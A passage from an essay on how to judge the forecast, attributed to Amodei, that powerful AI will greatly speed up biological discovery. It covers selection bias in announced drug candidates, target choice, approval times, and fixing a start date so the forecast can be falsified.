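Results for all 20 candidates would be particularly informative, because a company can choose to announce only its best one. Drug success rates also need careful comparison, since a developer may use AI mainly on targets that other companies have already shown to work. Approval times reflect how long patients wait more than how quickly researchers make discoveries, and they could stay long even if biological research moved ten times as fast.

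None of these measurements would be decisive before powerful AI arrives, and the definition of powerful AI includes superior ability in biology. If discoveries failed to speed up, a defender of the forecast could therefore always reply that the AI was not yet good enough at biology and that the forecast period had not begun. To prevent this, someone would have to set the starting date by tests that do not depend on the number of discoveries, such as whether a model can plan and interpret experiments better than leading biologists when neither knows the outcome. If a model passed and the yearly count of discoveries were still one or two after five years, that would be strong evidence against Amodei's claim.
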